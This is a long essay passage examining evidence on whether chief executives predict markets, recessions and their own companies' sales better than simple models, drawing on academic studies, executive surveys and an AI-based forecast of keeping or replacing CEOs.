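Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2017), in *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, recorded everything that 1,114 chief executives in Brazil, France, Germany, India, Britain and the United States did during one working week. An algorithm sorted the diaries into two types. "Leaders" spent more time in meetings with several senior executives from different departments, while "managers" spent more time with production staff and in one-to-one meetings. Companies with leaders performed better, but only from about three years after the leader arrived. The researchers attribute the difference to bad matches, in which a company that needs a leader has a manager instead, and do not conclude that leaders are better for every company.

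For *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018), Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria tracked 27 heads of large companies around the clock for 13 weeks. The executives spent about a fifth of their working time on strategy, about a quarter on reviewing parts of the business, and about a quarter on people and relationships. Meetings took up 72% of their working time. The study had no separate category for forecasting the economy, but that alone proves little about how much forecasting matters, because one good forecast might take an hour and be worth more than a year of meetings.

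Neither the diaries nor the other studies separate prediction from the rest of a chief executive's work. A diary records who was in the room, but not whether they were estimating next year's demand, choosing a finance director or persuading an unhappy customer to stay. The CEO effect combines all of these activities, and a hospital stay interrupts all of them. So the evidence supports the claim that some of what chief executives do is valuable, but not step one's claim about which part.

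### Why a correct call proves little

Defenders of chief executives often point instead to individuals who predicted a turning point. If 1,000 executives each make five up-or-down calls by tossing a coin, about 31 (1,000 ÷ 32) will get all five right. Those 31 will have remarkable records and explanations for their success, but each will still have only a 50% chance of getting the sixth call right.

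The perfect records would mislead a board even if some of the executives had real skill. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 are right 70% of the time and the other 900 toss coins. About 17 of the skilled executives and 28 of the coin-tossers will get all five calls right, so a board that hires one of these 45 will pick a coin-tosser more often than not. The executive it hires will get the sixth call right about 57% of the time.

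Berry and Fowler used American football to study how long a record must be before it is convincing. Bill Belichick had exceptional results in 17 seasons with the New England Patriots up to 2016, when the data end. Berry and Fowler simulated 10,000 leagues in which coaches made no difference, and in only five did any coach do as well for that long, so Belichick was very probably good. But no coach in the professional league's history had a record that passed the same test after only four seasons. Football coaches get a clear result every week, whereas a chief executive may face one or two recessions in a whole career.

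In *Is CEO Performance Persistent?*, the investment firm Verdad looked for such streaks among 2,420 chief executives. About 7% were in the top quarter for share-price performance in two successive three-year periods, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence for luck than it looks, because investors pay more for a company's shares once they know it has a good chief executive, which makes later gains harder to achieve.

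Correctly predicting an extreme outcome can even be a sign of poor judgement. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, start from the fact that forecasters work from imperfect signals. Suppose growth in a market averages 2%, and half of the variation in an early indicator is noise. When the indicator reads −4%, the best forecast is −1%, only halfway from the average to the indicator. Someone who overreacts will predict −4%, and if growth does fall that far, only the overreactor will have predicted it. Over many years, though, the overreactor's mean squared error will be twice that of the careful forecaster, and no better than that of someone who predicts 2% every year. Measured against that constant forecast, the careful forecaster has a skill score of 0.5 and the overreactor a score of zero.

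Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation for the Wall Street Journal. Economists who had correctly called extreme outcomes, defined as those at least 20% above or below the average forecast, tended to be less accurate overall. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, adds that people with one or two big contrarian successes became known as sages although they were wrong more often than right.

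A critic on the blog Daily Speculations objects that the newspaper data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005. The United States had no recession in that period, so the study does not directly test forecasts of recessions. The finding also does not rule out that a few people have better signals than everyone else, and they would also make extreme calls and be right. But a board that sees only the famous success cannot tell whether it came from better signals or luck.

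### Paying for luck

Boards also seem to have trouble telling skill from luck when they set pay. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, looked at gains that no chief executive could have caused. They worked out how much of oil companies' yearly performance came from the world oil price, and used exchange rates and average industry results for other companies. Chief executives' pay rose about as much for a dollar gained by luck as for any other dollar. Companies with a large shareholder on the board paid less for luck, which suggests that some other boards were inattentive.

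Later researchers disputed parts of this. Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn reported in 2006 that executives' pay rose more with good luck than it fell with bad luck. Naveen Daniel, Yuanzhi Li and Lalitha Naveen tested that claim again in *No Asymmetry in Pay for Luck* (2020) and found no such difference. Others accept that pay follows luck but think boards have good reasons for it. Paul Oyer argued in 2004 that when an industry booms, rivals offer its executives more, so their employers must pay more to keep them. Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Milbourn and Fenghua Song argued in 2010 that paying for an industry's performance encourages chief executives to move the company towards industries that are about to do well. Their argument assumes that executives can foresee which industries those are, so it is not evidence of that ability.

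The findings on dismissals conflict too. Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan (2015) found that boards are more likely to dismiss chief executives after a slump in the whole industry, as though the slump were their fault. In *Predicting forced CEO turnover using machine learning*, Zeng, Lu and Berkman found that boards ignore the part of a company's performance that its peers share.

### Asking an AI whether to dismiss the chief executive

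Some thirty years ago the economist Robin Hanson proposed using betting markets to help boards decide whether to dismiss a chief executive. Traders would bet on the share price if the board kept the chief executive and, separately, on the price if it dismissed them, and the board would act if the gap was large enough. Nobody built such a market. In 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch tried the idea with AI in *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later*. Its system forecast eight companies' earnings per share for the year to August 2029, once assuming the board keeps the chief executive and once assuming it decides now to find a replacement. Each run took about twenty minutes and cost about $30. FutureSearch also ran an ordinary forecast that didn't mention the decision.

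| Median forecast, dollars per share | Keep | Replace | Gap | Ordinary forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 7.13 | 5.93 | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Intuit | 24.83 | 23.00 | 1.83 | 26.80 |
| Adobe | 23.33 | 22.53 | 0.80 | 24.30 |
| Bank of America | 6.08 | 5.89 | 0.19 | 5.98 |
| 3M | 9.50 | 8.63 | 0.87 | 9.40 |
| Disney | 7.48 | 6.98 | 0.50 | 7.58 |
| Tesla | 2.35 | 2.33 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| UnitedHealth | 24.37 | 22.83 | 1.54 | 25.85 |

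The system forecast lower earnings after a dismissal at all eight companies, but the gaps are small relative to the uncertainty. Excluding Tesla, where there is almost no gap, they are 5% to 12% of the width of the system's 80% range for earnings if the chief executive stayed. For Boeing that range ran from $0.57 to $14.10. The gaps are not small in money, since Boeing's is a sixth of its forecast earnings. They also include the cost of a search and a handover, so they do not measure how good the present chief executive is. In an earlier exercise that named a willing successor at each company, FutureSearch's forecasts favoured a change at several of them.

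FutureSearch finds it reassuring that seven of the eight gaps in a second run came within 30 cents of the first, but a forecaster with a fixed bias against dismissals would be just as consistent. The ordinary forecasts are more worrying because, for five of the eight companies, they do not lie between the forecasts for keeping and replacing the chief executive. They should, since a board must do one or the other. Intuit's ordinary forecast is $1.97 above its forecast for keeping the chief executive, which is more than the gap between keeping and replacing.

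FutureSearch sells this kind of forecast, so it was testing its own product. Nobody can check the results before August 2029, and even then each company will have followed only one of the two paths.

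## How well executives predict the economy and the stock market

From June 2001 to March 2011, researchers at Duke University asked American finance chiefs every quarter what return they expected from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the next year. The finance chiefs also gave a low figure, which they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. These two figures form an 80% range.

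The finance chiefs' answers are the largest direct test of step three of the defence, the claim that executives predict market turns better than models can. The outcome is public, and hardly any finance chief could influence it. Researchers have since had a language model answer the same questions in the finance chiefs' place.

### Ranges that were far too narrow

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey) analysed 13,346 forecasts of stock market returns, most of them from the finance chiefs of medium-sized and large companies. The actual return fell inside the respondents' 80% ranges only 36% of the time. It was below the range in 30.5% of cases and above it in 33.2%, though each should have happened about 10% of the time. Since the misses were split almost evenly between high and low, the main fault was that the ranges were too narrow, and optimism played a smaller part.

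The executives' average range ran from −2.7% to 11.8%, a width of 14.5 percentage points. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80% of one-year stock market returns ran from −13.4% to 28.8%, a width of 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the answers had a range that wide. A spreadsheet that repeated the readily available historical figures every quarter would have given much more realistic ranges.

Share prices swung sharply in the 2000s, but even in the calmest stretch, from June 2003 to November 2006, the return fell inside finance chiefs' ranges only 59% of the time. When options prices showed that traders expected above-average volatility, the figure was 23%. Finance chiefs did widen their ranges at such times, mostly by lowering the low end, but by much too little. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the first quarter of 2008, a few months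 into a recession, none of the 280 respondents gave a range that included the next year's return, a fall of 47%. The historical range would have missed that fall too, but a finance chief with a special sense for market turns should have done better.

Poor numeracy does not seem to explain why the respondents were over-precise about the stock market. The Duke researchers once asked them to work out, without a calculator, how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million if the money doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% guessed between 19 and 21. Those who guessed badly were no more over-precise about the stock market than the rest. Only 5% to 8% of the people invited to a typical survey replied, so the respondents may be unusual, but Ben-David and colleagues looked for signs that over-precise or optimistic people were more likely to reply and found none. Finance chiefs at larger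 companies did slightly better than those at smaller ones, at 38% against 34%.

The result also holds for chief executives, at least in Japan. Ben-David and colleagues cite a replication by Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki, which found that the Japanese market's return fell inside chief executives' 80% ranges 36.3% of the time between 2000 and 2011. The figure for American finance chiefs was also 36.3%.

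### The forecasts against an average

Someone can be badly over-precise and still make good forecasts, so Ben-David and colleagues compared the finance chiefs' average forecast in each of the 40 surveys with the return over the following year. If the forecasts had been good, the return would have risen by about one point for each one-point rise in the forecast, which is a slope of 1. The slope would have been 0 if the forecasts had contained no information.

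The estimated slope was 0.7, with a standard error of 3.6, so the data are compatible with any slope from about −6 to 8. The estimate is this imprecise because the average forecast hardly moved from one survey to the next while actual returns varied widely, and because 40 overlapping one-year returns amount to only about ten separate years. The researchers found no sign that the forecasts predicted returns, but they had too little data to rule it out. They also found weak evidence that finance chiefs worried at the wrong time. When the average low figure was lower than usual and the other answers were the same, the market tended to do better over the next year.

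Finance chiefs' forecasts of annual stock returns were too high on average, but a forecast based on the historical average would have been further off. They expected 5.8% a year on average, about 3.1 points more than the actual return. Someone who had always forecast 8.4%, the average for 1950 to 2011, would have been nearly 6 points too high. Boutros and colleagues later extended the data to 2018, with 14,800 forecasts from more than 2,800 people whom they could follow over time. Over that longer period, forecasts and actual returns both averaged 5.0%, so the forecasts had no bias overall. Later forecasts that were too low must have offset the overestimates of the first decade.

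Being unbiased does not require foresight, since someone who answered 5% in every survey would also have been unbiased. Neither study includes a skill score for the finance chiefs, but a rough one can be calculated. Yearly returns in the longer period had a standard deviation of 17.1 points, so always forecasting 5% would have given a mean squared error of 17.1², or 292. In a typical survey, individual finance chiefs differed from the average answer by about 4.7 points. If those differences were random, they would add 4.7², or 22, to the error and raise it to 314. The skill score against the constant forecast would be 1 − 314/292, or about −0.08.

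That baseline is unfair because nobody knew in 2001 that the average would turn out to be 5%. A forecaster who used 8.4% instead would have had a mean squared error of about 304, only 3% lower than the finance chief's 314. A typical finance chief was therefore about as accurate as a long-run average. Almost all of the error, for both the finance chief and the baseline, came from swings that neither predicted.

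The stock market is also among the hardest things an executive could have to forecast. If there were reliable public signs that shares would rise next year, investors would buy now and the rise would happen early. Failing to beat the average is therefore normal, even among professional investors. Still, the largest set of forecasts contains no sign that executives are an exception and can foresee turns in the market.

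### Learning from misses

Boutros and colleagues could test whether executives learn from experience that they are too sure of themselves, because many people answered the survey repeatedly, four of them more than 40 times. When the return fell outside someone's range, the next range was on average 2.0 points wider, up from only 12.3 points. When the return fell inside the range, the next one was 5.6 points narrower.

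Executives also responded less as their misses accumulated, widening their ranges by 3.0 points after the first miss and not at all by the ninth. If the increase shrank evenly from 3.0 points to zero over nine misses, it would add up to 13.5 points. A range that began at 12.3 points would then reach about 26, well short of the 40.6 points implied by the historical record from 1950 to 2018, and hits along the way would narrow it again. Those who were most over-precise at first widened their ranges by only 3% after a miss, compared with 24% for the best calibrated. After mid-2011 the return fell inside the ranges only 24% of the time, worse than in the first decade.

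Boutros and colleagues show that a rational learner who started out far too certain would behave in roughly this way, because someone very sure of a belief changes it little when one result contradicts it. The executives' ranges are still poor forecasts, even if this explains why they change so little.

Over-precision may also affect decisions. Ben-David and colleagues found that companies invested more when their finance chiefs were more over-precise in ten-year market forecasts. A one-standard-deviation difference in over-precision was associated with extra investment of 0.6% of assets, compared with average investment of 8.7%. Companies whose finance chiefs were over-precise in one-year forecasts borrowed slightly more. The researchers could not tell whether overconfident finance chiefs cause companies to invest and borrow more or whether companies that invest and borrow more hire overconfident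 people.

### The recession that did not come

Executives should be better at forecasting recessions than share prices. Share prices respond to news at once, but the economy moves more slowly, and executives see orders, hiring and unpaid bills before statisticians do. The best-known test came in 2022, when US interest rates and inflation were both rising fast.

Between 19 September and 3 October 2022, the Conference Board, a business research group, asked 136 chief executives what economic conditions they were preparing for over the next 12 to 18 months. Its *CEO confidence Q4 2022* (2022) reported that 98% were "preparing for a US recession". Of those, 85% expected a brief and shallow one, Fox Business reported in *98% of CEOs are prepping for US recession*. The US had no recession in 2022, 2023 or 2024.

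It can be sensible to prepare for a recession that seems unlikely, so preparing for one is not the same as predicting one. But other polls with plainer wording got similar answers. In December 2022 the magazine Chief Executive asked American chief executives for their predictions for 2023, and 95% expected the country to be in recession for at least part of the year. Of those, 90% expected a mild recession, or about 86% of everyone polled. The magazine did not give the number of respondents. Its scorecard a year later, Chief Executive's *2023* (2023), instead gave the share expecting a mild recession as 90% of everyone polled.

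Consultancies had been finding the same pessimism. KPMG found that 91% of American chief executives expected a recession, and only a third of those thought it would be short and mild (MacLellan, 2022, *What America's top CEOs are worried about as they look ahead*). In December 2022 EY polled 1,200 chief executives around the world and found that 98% expected a downturn. More than half of all those polled expected one worse than the global financial crisis (Zillman and Murray, 2023, *55% of CEOs say this recession will be worse*).

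The chief executives in the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large American companies, came closest to being right. In a survey quoted by the blog Economic Greenfield (2022), they forecast economic growth of 1.2% for 2023, a slowdown without a recession. The economy grew more than twice as fast. A no-change forecast, which repeats the 2022 growth rate of roughly 2%, would have been more accurate.

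| When | Who asked | Respondents | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Chief Executive | 150 | 61% expected no recession in 2022 |
| Summer 2022 | The Conference Board | not stated | 93% preparing for one within 12–18 months |
| September–October 2022 | The Conference Board | 136 | 98% preparing for one |
| December 2022 | Chief Executive | not stated | 95% expected one in 2023 |
| January 2023 | The Conference Board | 142 | 93% preparing for one |
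| Late 2023 | The Conference Board | not stated | 72% expected one |
| April 2024 | The Conference Board | 136 | 35% expected one |
| May 2025 | The Conference Board | 133 | 83% expected one |
| Summer 2025 | The Conference Board | not stated | 36% expected one |

The executives were slow to drop the idea. In The Conference Board's *CEO confidence Q1 2023* (2023), 93% were still preparing for a recession, and The Conference Board (2024) reported that the share expecting one did not fall to 35% until April 2024. The next alarm came in spring 2025, after President Trump announced very high tariffs. In The Conference Board's *CEO Confidence Declined Significantly in Q2 2025* (2025), 83% expected a recession within 12 to 18 months. One quarter later, when the trade war with China had eased, the share was 36%, as CFO Dive reported. Those 18 months ended in November 2026. Growth was weak in some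 quarters, with annual rates as low as 0.1% at the start of 2025 and 0.2% at the end of it, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. But it did not turn negative in any quarter up to the third of 2026, when BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put it at 4.3%. (BEA is the government's statistics office for national output.)

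A fall from 83% to 36% in three months suggests that executives were reacting to the same headlines as everyone else. That is sensible, but a model using news data could do the same. If executives all get their view of the economy from the same newspapers and economists, their 133 similar answers are not independent evidence, and they will all make the same mistakes. Economists have a poor record of predicting recessions, and those at the Conference Board also expected one to begin before the end of 2022, according to The Conference Board's *US CEOs say they are preparing for a brief and shallow recession*.

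Simple base rates would have been more accurate. Eleven US recessions began between 1950 and 2025, about one every seven years, so the chance that one begins in any given 18 months is roughly one in five. An executive who "expects" a recession presumably puts the chance above one half. If no recession comes, the squared error is 0.25 for a 50% forecast and 0.04 for the one-in-five forecast. If one does come, the base rate is less accurate, with an error of 0.64 against 0.25. Someone who relies on the base rate will never predict a turning point, so executives could still add value by spotting the rare real one. The Duke answers from early 2008 give little reason to think they do.

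### What executives knew about their own companies

Most chief executives reported steady or rising demand for their own products while they were preparing for a recession. In the Conference Board's autumn 2022 survey, about 20% said demand had risen over the previous three months, and 54% said it had stayed about the same. The Conference Board's *CEO Confidence Deteriorated Further in Q3* (2022) found that three-quarters had also reported steady or rising demand in the summer survey. Half expected to hire more people over the next year, and 82% expected to maintain or increase their capital spending.

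The executives had better information about their own companies than about the country. Someone who ignored their opinions about the economy and added up their reports on demand and hiring would rightly have been less alarmed. This supports a weaker version of step three, that executives know useful things before those things appear in official statistics. But a report that demand held up last quarter describes the past, and demand usually holds up just before a recession too. A statistical model could also use such reports, if executives kept supplying them.

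Executives' answers also depend heavily on who asks them and what they are asked. Two reports published a month apart in 2026 gave opposite pictures of chief executives' mood, so at most one can turn out to be a good guide to 2027. In September, *CEO confidence in the economy at a 4-year high* (Brown and Irwin, 2026) reported a marked improvement. In October, *CEO confidence drops into negative territory* (Peck, 2026) reported that the Conference Board's index of confidence had fallen to 46, where anything below 50 means that negative answers outnumber positive ones.

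### The Dow and other predictions

Some of the predictions for 2023 in Chief Executive magazine's polls were right. In December 2022, 53% of respondents thought that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, would end 2023 between 35,000 and 40,000. It passed 37,000 in December 2023. The index was below 35,000 when they answered, so a no-change forecast would have been wrong. The 82% who predicted that inflation would gradually subside were also right. Predicting both a recession and a rising stock market can be consistent, because share prices often recover before the economy does. *CEOs Predict Better Business Conditions By End Of 2023*, another of the magazine's polls from December 2022, found that 199 chief executives expected a recovery by the end of 2023.

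The prediction for the Dow is less impressive given that the previous year's was wrong. Chief Executive (2022) reported that in December 2021 most of the 150 chief executives polled had also chosen 35,000 to 40,000, for the end of 2022, but the index ended that year at about 33,000. A rule that adds the long-run average return of 8.4% to the current level would have picked the same range as the executives in both years, so it would also have been right once and wrong once.

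The executives mostly missed the biggest economic change of 2022. Nearly all of them expected the US Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, but only 13% expected a rise of more than one percentage point, and the actual rise was more than four. In politics, 81% expected Ron DeSantis to be the bookmakers' favourite for president by December 2023, and none chose Donald Trump. The magazine calls its scoring unscientific, and a few questions with broad answers cannot show much about the executives' skill.

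### Do companies sell shares at the top?

Executives may answer surveys carelessly and reveal their real opinions through their financial decisions. If they could tell that the stock market was about to do badly, they would sell new shares beforehand, while prices were high, and borrow when prices were low.

The economists Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler reported in 2000 that American companies seem to time the stock market, tending to issue more shares relative to debt before poor returns on the whole market. They measured this each year by dividing the value of new shares by the total value of new shares and new debt. In data for 1927 to 2001, a ratio one standard deviation above its average went with a return over the next year that was 6.4 percentage points lower than usual, after inflation. That is a large difference, since the usual return was about 8%. The ratio accounts for roughly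 a tenth of the variation in yearly returns.

Butler, Grullon and Weston (2005), in *Can Managers Forecast Aggregate Market Returns?*, argued that this pattern is an illusion, which they called pseudo market timing. Executives issue more shares after prices have risen, and in a short run of data that alone can make them appear to predict the market. In a made-up two-year example, a coin toss decides each year whether the market returns +20% or −10%, and companies know nothing about future returns. They issue $100 billion of shares before the first year. Before the second, they issue $120 billion if the market has just risen and $80 billion if it has just fallen.

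| Return in year 1 | Return in year 2 | Issued before year 1 | Issued before year 2 | Pattern in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20% | +20% | 100 | 120 | none |
| +20% | −10% | 100 | 120 | more shares came before the lower return |
| −10% | +20% | 100 | 80 | fewer shares came before the higher return |
| −10% | −10% | 100 | 80 | none |

All four histories are equally likely. In two of them, the companies seem to have sold more shares before the worse year, and they never seem to have sold more before the better one. So someone who analyses many such histories will find, on average, that share issues predict poor returns. Yet no investor could have profited, because whether $100 billion would later look like a lot or a little depended on year 1's return, which nobody could know in advance.

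Baker, Taliaferro and Wurgler (2006), in *Predicting Returns with Managerial Decision Variables*, agreed that companies can seem to foresee returns when they are only issuing shares in response to rising prices, but argued that this illusion is small. It fades as the years of data increase, because each year's return then has less influence on whether another year's issues look high. It is also weaker if companies respond only slightly to rising prices, and the real correlation between surprises in share issues and the same year's return is only 0.14. Baker and his co-authors simulated 50,000 histories of 75 years in which companies had no foresight but reacted to prices as strongly as real companies do. The average effect was −0.11 points, or 1.7% of the real one, and only 0.6% of the simulated histories had an effect as strong as the real one. Even when they made issues follow prices as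 closely as possible, the illusion explained only 12% of the effect. They could reproduce the whole effect only by also making issues more persistent and cutting the data to ten years.

That convincingly answers the specific objection. Two of the three researchers were defending their own earlier finding, but the simulations follow a standard method and the margin is wide. The researchers ran the same test on other executive decisions.

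| When this was one standard deviation higher | Years of data | Later return, compared with usual | Part explained by the illusion | Chance of so strong an effect without foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares as a proportion of new shares and debt | 75 | 6.4 points lower over a year | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Companies' planned growth in investment | 45 | 7.2 points lower over a year | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Long-term debt as a proportion of new debt | 45 | 9.9 points lower over three years, on government bonds | 1.1% | 0.7% |
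| Proportion of companies whose insiders were net buyers | 19 | 5.0 points higher over a year | 24% | 11.9% |

The row on planned investment is hard to reconcile with the defence. Executives who knew that the market was about to do badly might sell shares, but they would be unlikely to plan more factories. One explanation for both is that investors sometimes pay high prices because they are content with low future returns. Companies can then raise money cheaply, so they sell shares and build. Poor returns follow because the starting prices were high, even if no executive foresaw them. Another explanation is that executives and investors are over-optimistic at the same time. Baker and colleagues tested whether the correlations are real, but their test cannot distinguish these explanations from foresight.

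The effect is also too weak to identify most downturns. The usual return is 8.1%, and the predicted return falls by 6.4 points for each standard deviation increase in the proportion of shares in new issues. The predicted return therefore becomes negative only when that proportion is more than about 1.3 standard deviations above its average.

Companies appear to take on long-term debt just before long-term bonds do badly, which is the right time for a borrower to lock in a rate. Butler and colleagues noted that this apparent foresight weakens once the analysis allows for a single sharp change in bond returns in the early 1980s. Baker and colleagues objected that nobody knew beforehand that the change was coming, so allowing for it removes what would show foresight. Their logic is right, but the 45 years of data contain, in effect, one big turning point, and one correct call is very little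 evidence of foresight even if thousands of companies made it.

### From correlation to forecast

These correlations use the whole period at once, so they do not show how an investor would have done at the time. Goyal and Welch ran a harder test in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*. For each date, they used only earlier data to estimate the relationship and make a forecast, which they compared with the average return up to then. They tried a long list of published predictors, including a measure of companies' net share issues, and found that none would have helped a real investor to forecast returns better than that average. Their share-issue measure differs from Baker and Wurgler's, so this is not a direct refutation, but the historical average is the right baseline.

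Predictors of this kind have generally become less reliable over time. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) retested 46 of them on data up to 2021 in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*. Of the 29 that researchers had proposed since the earlier work, more than a third no longer held up even when tested on the whole period, and half of the rest forecast poorly. A small number still performed reasonably well.

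If share issues do carry a real signal about the stock market, it comes from thousands of separate decisions. No finance chief needs a view about the whole market, and each may think only that their own company's shares are expensive. The total appears in public statistics, where a model can use it. This would not clearly favour either models or executives, because the model would be copying executives' collective judgement and would lose its signal if companies stopped employing people to make those decisions.

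### Buybacks

When a company buys back its own shares, its executives are often implying that the price is too low. David Ikenberry, Josef Lakonishok and Theo Vermaelen found in 1995 that these executives had often been right. In the four years after American companies announced buybacks in the 1980s, their shares returned about 12 percentage points more than those of similar companies, and about 45 points more if the shares were cheap relative to the company's assets. This is some of the better evidence for executives' judgement, but it concerns the value of one company compared with others and has no bearing on whether executives can predict recessions.

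Total share buybacks suggest that executives time the market poorly. Companies in the S&P 500 spent about $172 billion on buybacks in the third quarter of 2007, then a record. The index peaked that October, and a recession began in December. In the second quarter of 2009, soon after share prices hit their low, they spent about $24 billion. This partly reflects how much cash was available, since companies have more to spare in booms and hoard it in crises, and many could not have borrowed at a reasonable rate in 2009. But an executive who had foreseen the crisis in 2007 would have kept the cash.

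Baker and Wurgler's evidence that companies sell shares before poor years for the stock market is based on a ratio that counts new shares sold but not buybacks, which were the part of companies' trading that went worst in 2007.

### Executives trading for themselves

Executives have the clearest incentive to be right when they trade with their own money. American law requires senior executives, directors and large shareholders to report their trades in their company's shares. The economist Nejat Seyhun used these reports to calculate the proportion of listed companies at which these insiders bought more than they sold. When that proportion was one standard deviation above its average, the market's return over the next year was about 5 percentage points higher than usual.

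Pseudo market timing is a more serious worry here, because insiders tend to buy when prices fall and the data cover only 19 years. In simulations by Baker and colleagues, insiders with no foresight produced about a quarter of the actual effect on average. In 11.9% of the simulations they produced an effect at least as large as the actual one, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. After correcting for pseudo market timing, the estimated effect is still about 4 points. The evidence suggests that insiders have some foresight, but it is not conclusive.

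Executives also judged the market well after the crash of October 1987. They did not foresee it, but Seyhun found that insiders bought in record numbers just afterwards, and that the shares they bought most heavily did better than others in 1988. Most people find it hard to buy when everyone else is selling, but insiders knew that little had changed at their own companies and recognised that prices had fallen too far.

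For a board considering a model, it matters how much of this skill comes from inside knowledge and how much from the habit of buying after prices fall. A formula can copy the habit without any information about the companies. To use the inside knowledge, it would need either insiders who keep trading and reporting their trades, or access to the order books and accounts they see.

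## How well executives predict their own company's results

Step three of the defence is most likely to be true when executives forecast their own company, because inside knowledge should help them most there. The finance chiefs in the Duke survey had no private information about the stock market as a whole. But the head of a company knows which customers are about to sign, which product is late and which factory is idle, and a model fitted to past sales has none of this information.

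### Paying owners to be right

Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, paid American business owners to forecast accurately. They worked with a large payments company, whose records showed exactly how much money each business had taken in. Between 2019 and early 2024 they collected 18,060 forecasts from 6,594 businesses, about 94% of them from a founder or the current chief executive. The median business had two employees and took in $72,000 a year.

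Each owner forecast how much would come in through the payments company over the next three months. Owners received a fee for taking part, and those whose forecast was within 10% of the result usually won another $25. Only 18% of the forecasts were that close. The average forecast was 16% too high, and it was too high in all ten rounds of the survey, before, during and after the pandemic. The researchers measured each error as a percentage of the midpoint between forecast and result, so an owner who forecast $110 and took $90 was 20% too high. Individual errors were often much larger than the average. Their root mean square was about 90%, roughly the error of an owner who forecast $26,000 and took $10,000.

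The owners were also too sure of their forecasts. In the later rounds they gave a lowest and a highest figure as well as a central forecast, and 39% of results fell outside that range. In 2022 they put their chance of winning the prize at 63% on average.

Owners whom the researchers did not try to help hit the target 17.4% of the time. If they had forecast the same sales as last quarter, they would have hit it about 19.3% of the time, or 1.9 percentage points more often. This no-change forecast ignores new orders, new products and Christmas, all of which the owners knew about. It still missed about four times out of five, because the sales of very small businesses vary a lot from quarter to quarter. Hit rates count only the forecasts that came close, so the owners could still have had a smaller mean squared error. But the result does not support the idea that people who run a business can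 predict its sales better than a formula can.

The forecasts covered only revenue that came through one payments company, on average about 60% of a business's total. This partial coverage does not explain the errors, because the average forecast was still 15% too high among businesses that took more than 99% of their revenue that way.

Average errors differed widely between owners. Among the 457 businesses that made at least eight forecasts, one in ten had an average error below −37% and one in ten had an average error above +51%. Differences between businesses accounted for 30% of the variation in errors, or about 21% after the same correction for overfitting that lowers estimates of the CEO effect. That is still enough for a formula to improve an owner's forecasts using only the owner's past errors.

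### What four experiments changed

Perhaps the owners were careless or had never practised forecasting. Bloom and colleagues tested such explanations with four randomised trials. They also asked 53 researchers, mostly economists, to predict the trials' results.

| What randomly chosen owners did or received | Change in hit rate, in points | Change in average optimism, in points | Change in hit rate that economists predicted |
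|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up their last three months' revenue | +2.0 | −3.7 | +7.8 |
| A $400 prize for accuracy | +3.5 | about −8 | +5.7 |
| Practised on up to ten invented businesses | −1.4 (could be chance) | no clear change | +10.9 |
| Described a range of outcomes before forecasting | −0.6 (could be chance) | no clear change | +9.3 |

The payments company already showed every owner their past revenue on a free online dashboard. When the researchers told some owners to open it, those owners took about 45 seconds longer over the survey, and their hit rate rose from 17.2% to 19.2%. That is almost exactly what the no-change forecast, which repeats last quarter's sales, would have achieved. The gain had disappeared by the next survey. The researchers estimate that owners who ignored the dashboard were giving up the equivalent of $500 an hour, and suggest that they were too confident to think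 they needed it.

Larger prizes made owners spend more time on the forecast, from about 50 seconds with no prize to about 110 seconds with a prize of $300 or more. Prizes above $200 removed nearly all of the average optimism. But they had no clear effect on the mean squared error, because average optimism accounts for only about 3% of it. Most of the error comes from individual owners forecasting much too high or much too low.

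The training result is the hardest for defenders of executive judgement to explain. Owners saw a graph of an invented company's revenue, forecast the next quarter, and then saw a suggested answer, which gave a weight of one half to the latest quarter and one sixth to each of the three before it. Sales of 60, 90, 120 and 150 would therefore lead to a forecast of 120. Over ten examples the owners' errors fell by about half, but they then forecast their own sales no better than the untrained owners did. They had learned to follow a sensible formula for the invented company but not to use it for their own. They may have thought their knowledge of their own business made the formula unnecessary, but their hit rate suggests it did not.

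The last trial only moved a question about best and worst outcomes to just before the forecast, so it is weak evidence against the more thorough scenario planning that large companies do.

The economists were overconfident too. They expected owners to hit the target 47% of the time, and predicted the largest effects for the two experiments that had no effect. Bloom and colleagues point out that most earlier research was on large companies, which often have professional forecasters. In a survey they cite, 45% of American companies with at least 500 employees had them, compared with 7% of those with fewer than ten.

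### Larger companies

Early each year the Bank of Italy asks about 4,000 companies with at least 20 employees to forecast their sales for that year. Ma, Ropele and colleagues (2020), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Distortions in Managerial Forecasts*, compared the forecasts for 2002 to 2017 with the companies' accounts. These forecasts were much better than those of the American owners, and were about 1% too high on average. They helped to predict sales even after the researchers allowed for the previous year's sales, so the managers knew something that a no-change forecast would miss.

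However, about 32% of their error in one year tended to recur the next. Suppose a company forecasts sales of €100 million and sells €110 million, so its forecast was about 10% too low. Its next forecast will probably be about 3% too low. If the managers forecast €120 million, a better forecast is about €124 million. This correction requires no knowledge of the company's products or customers.

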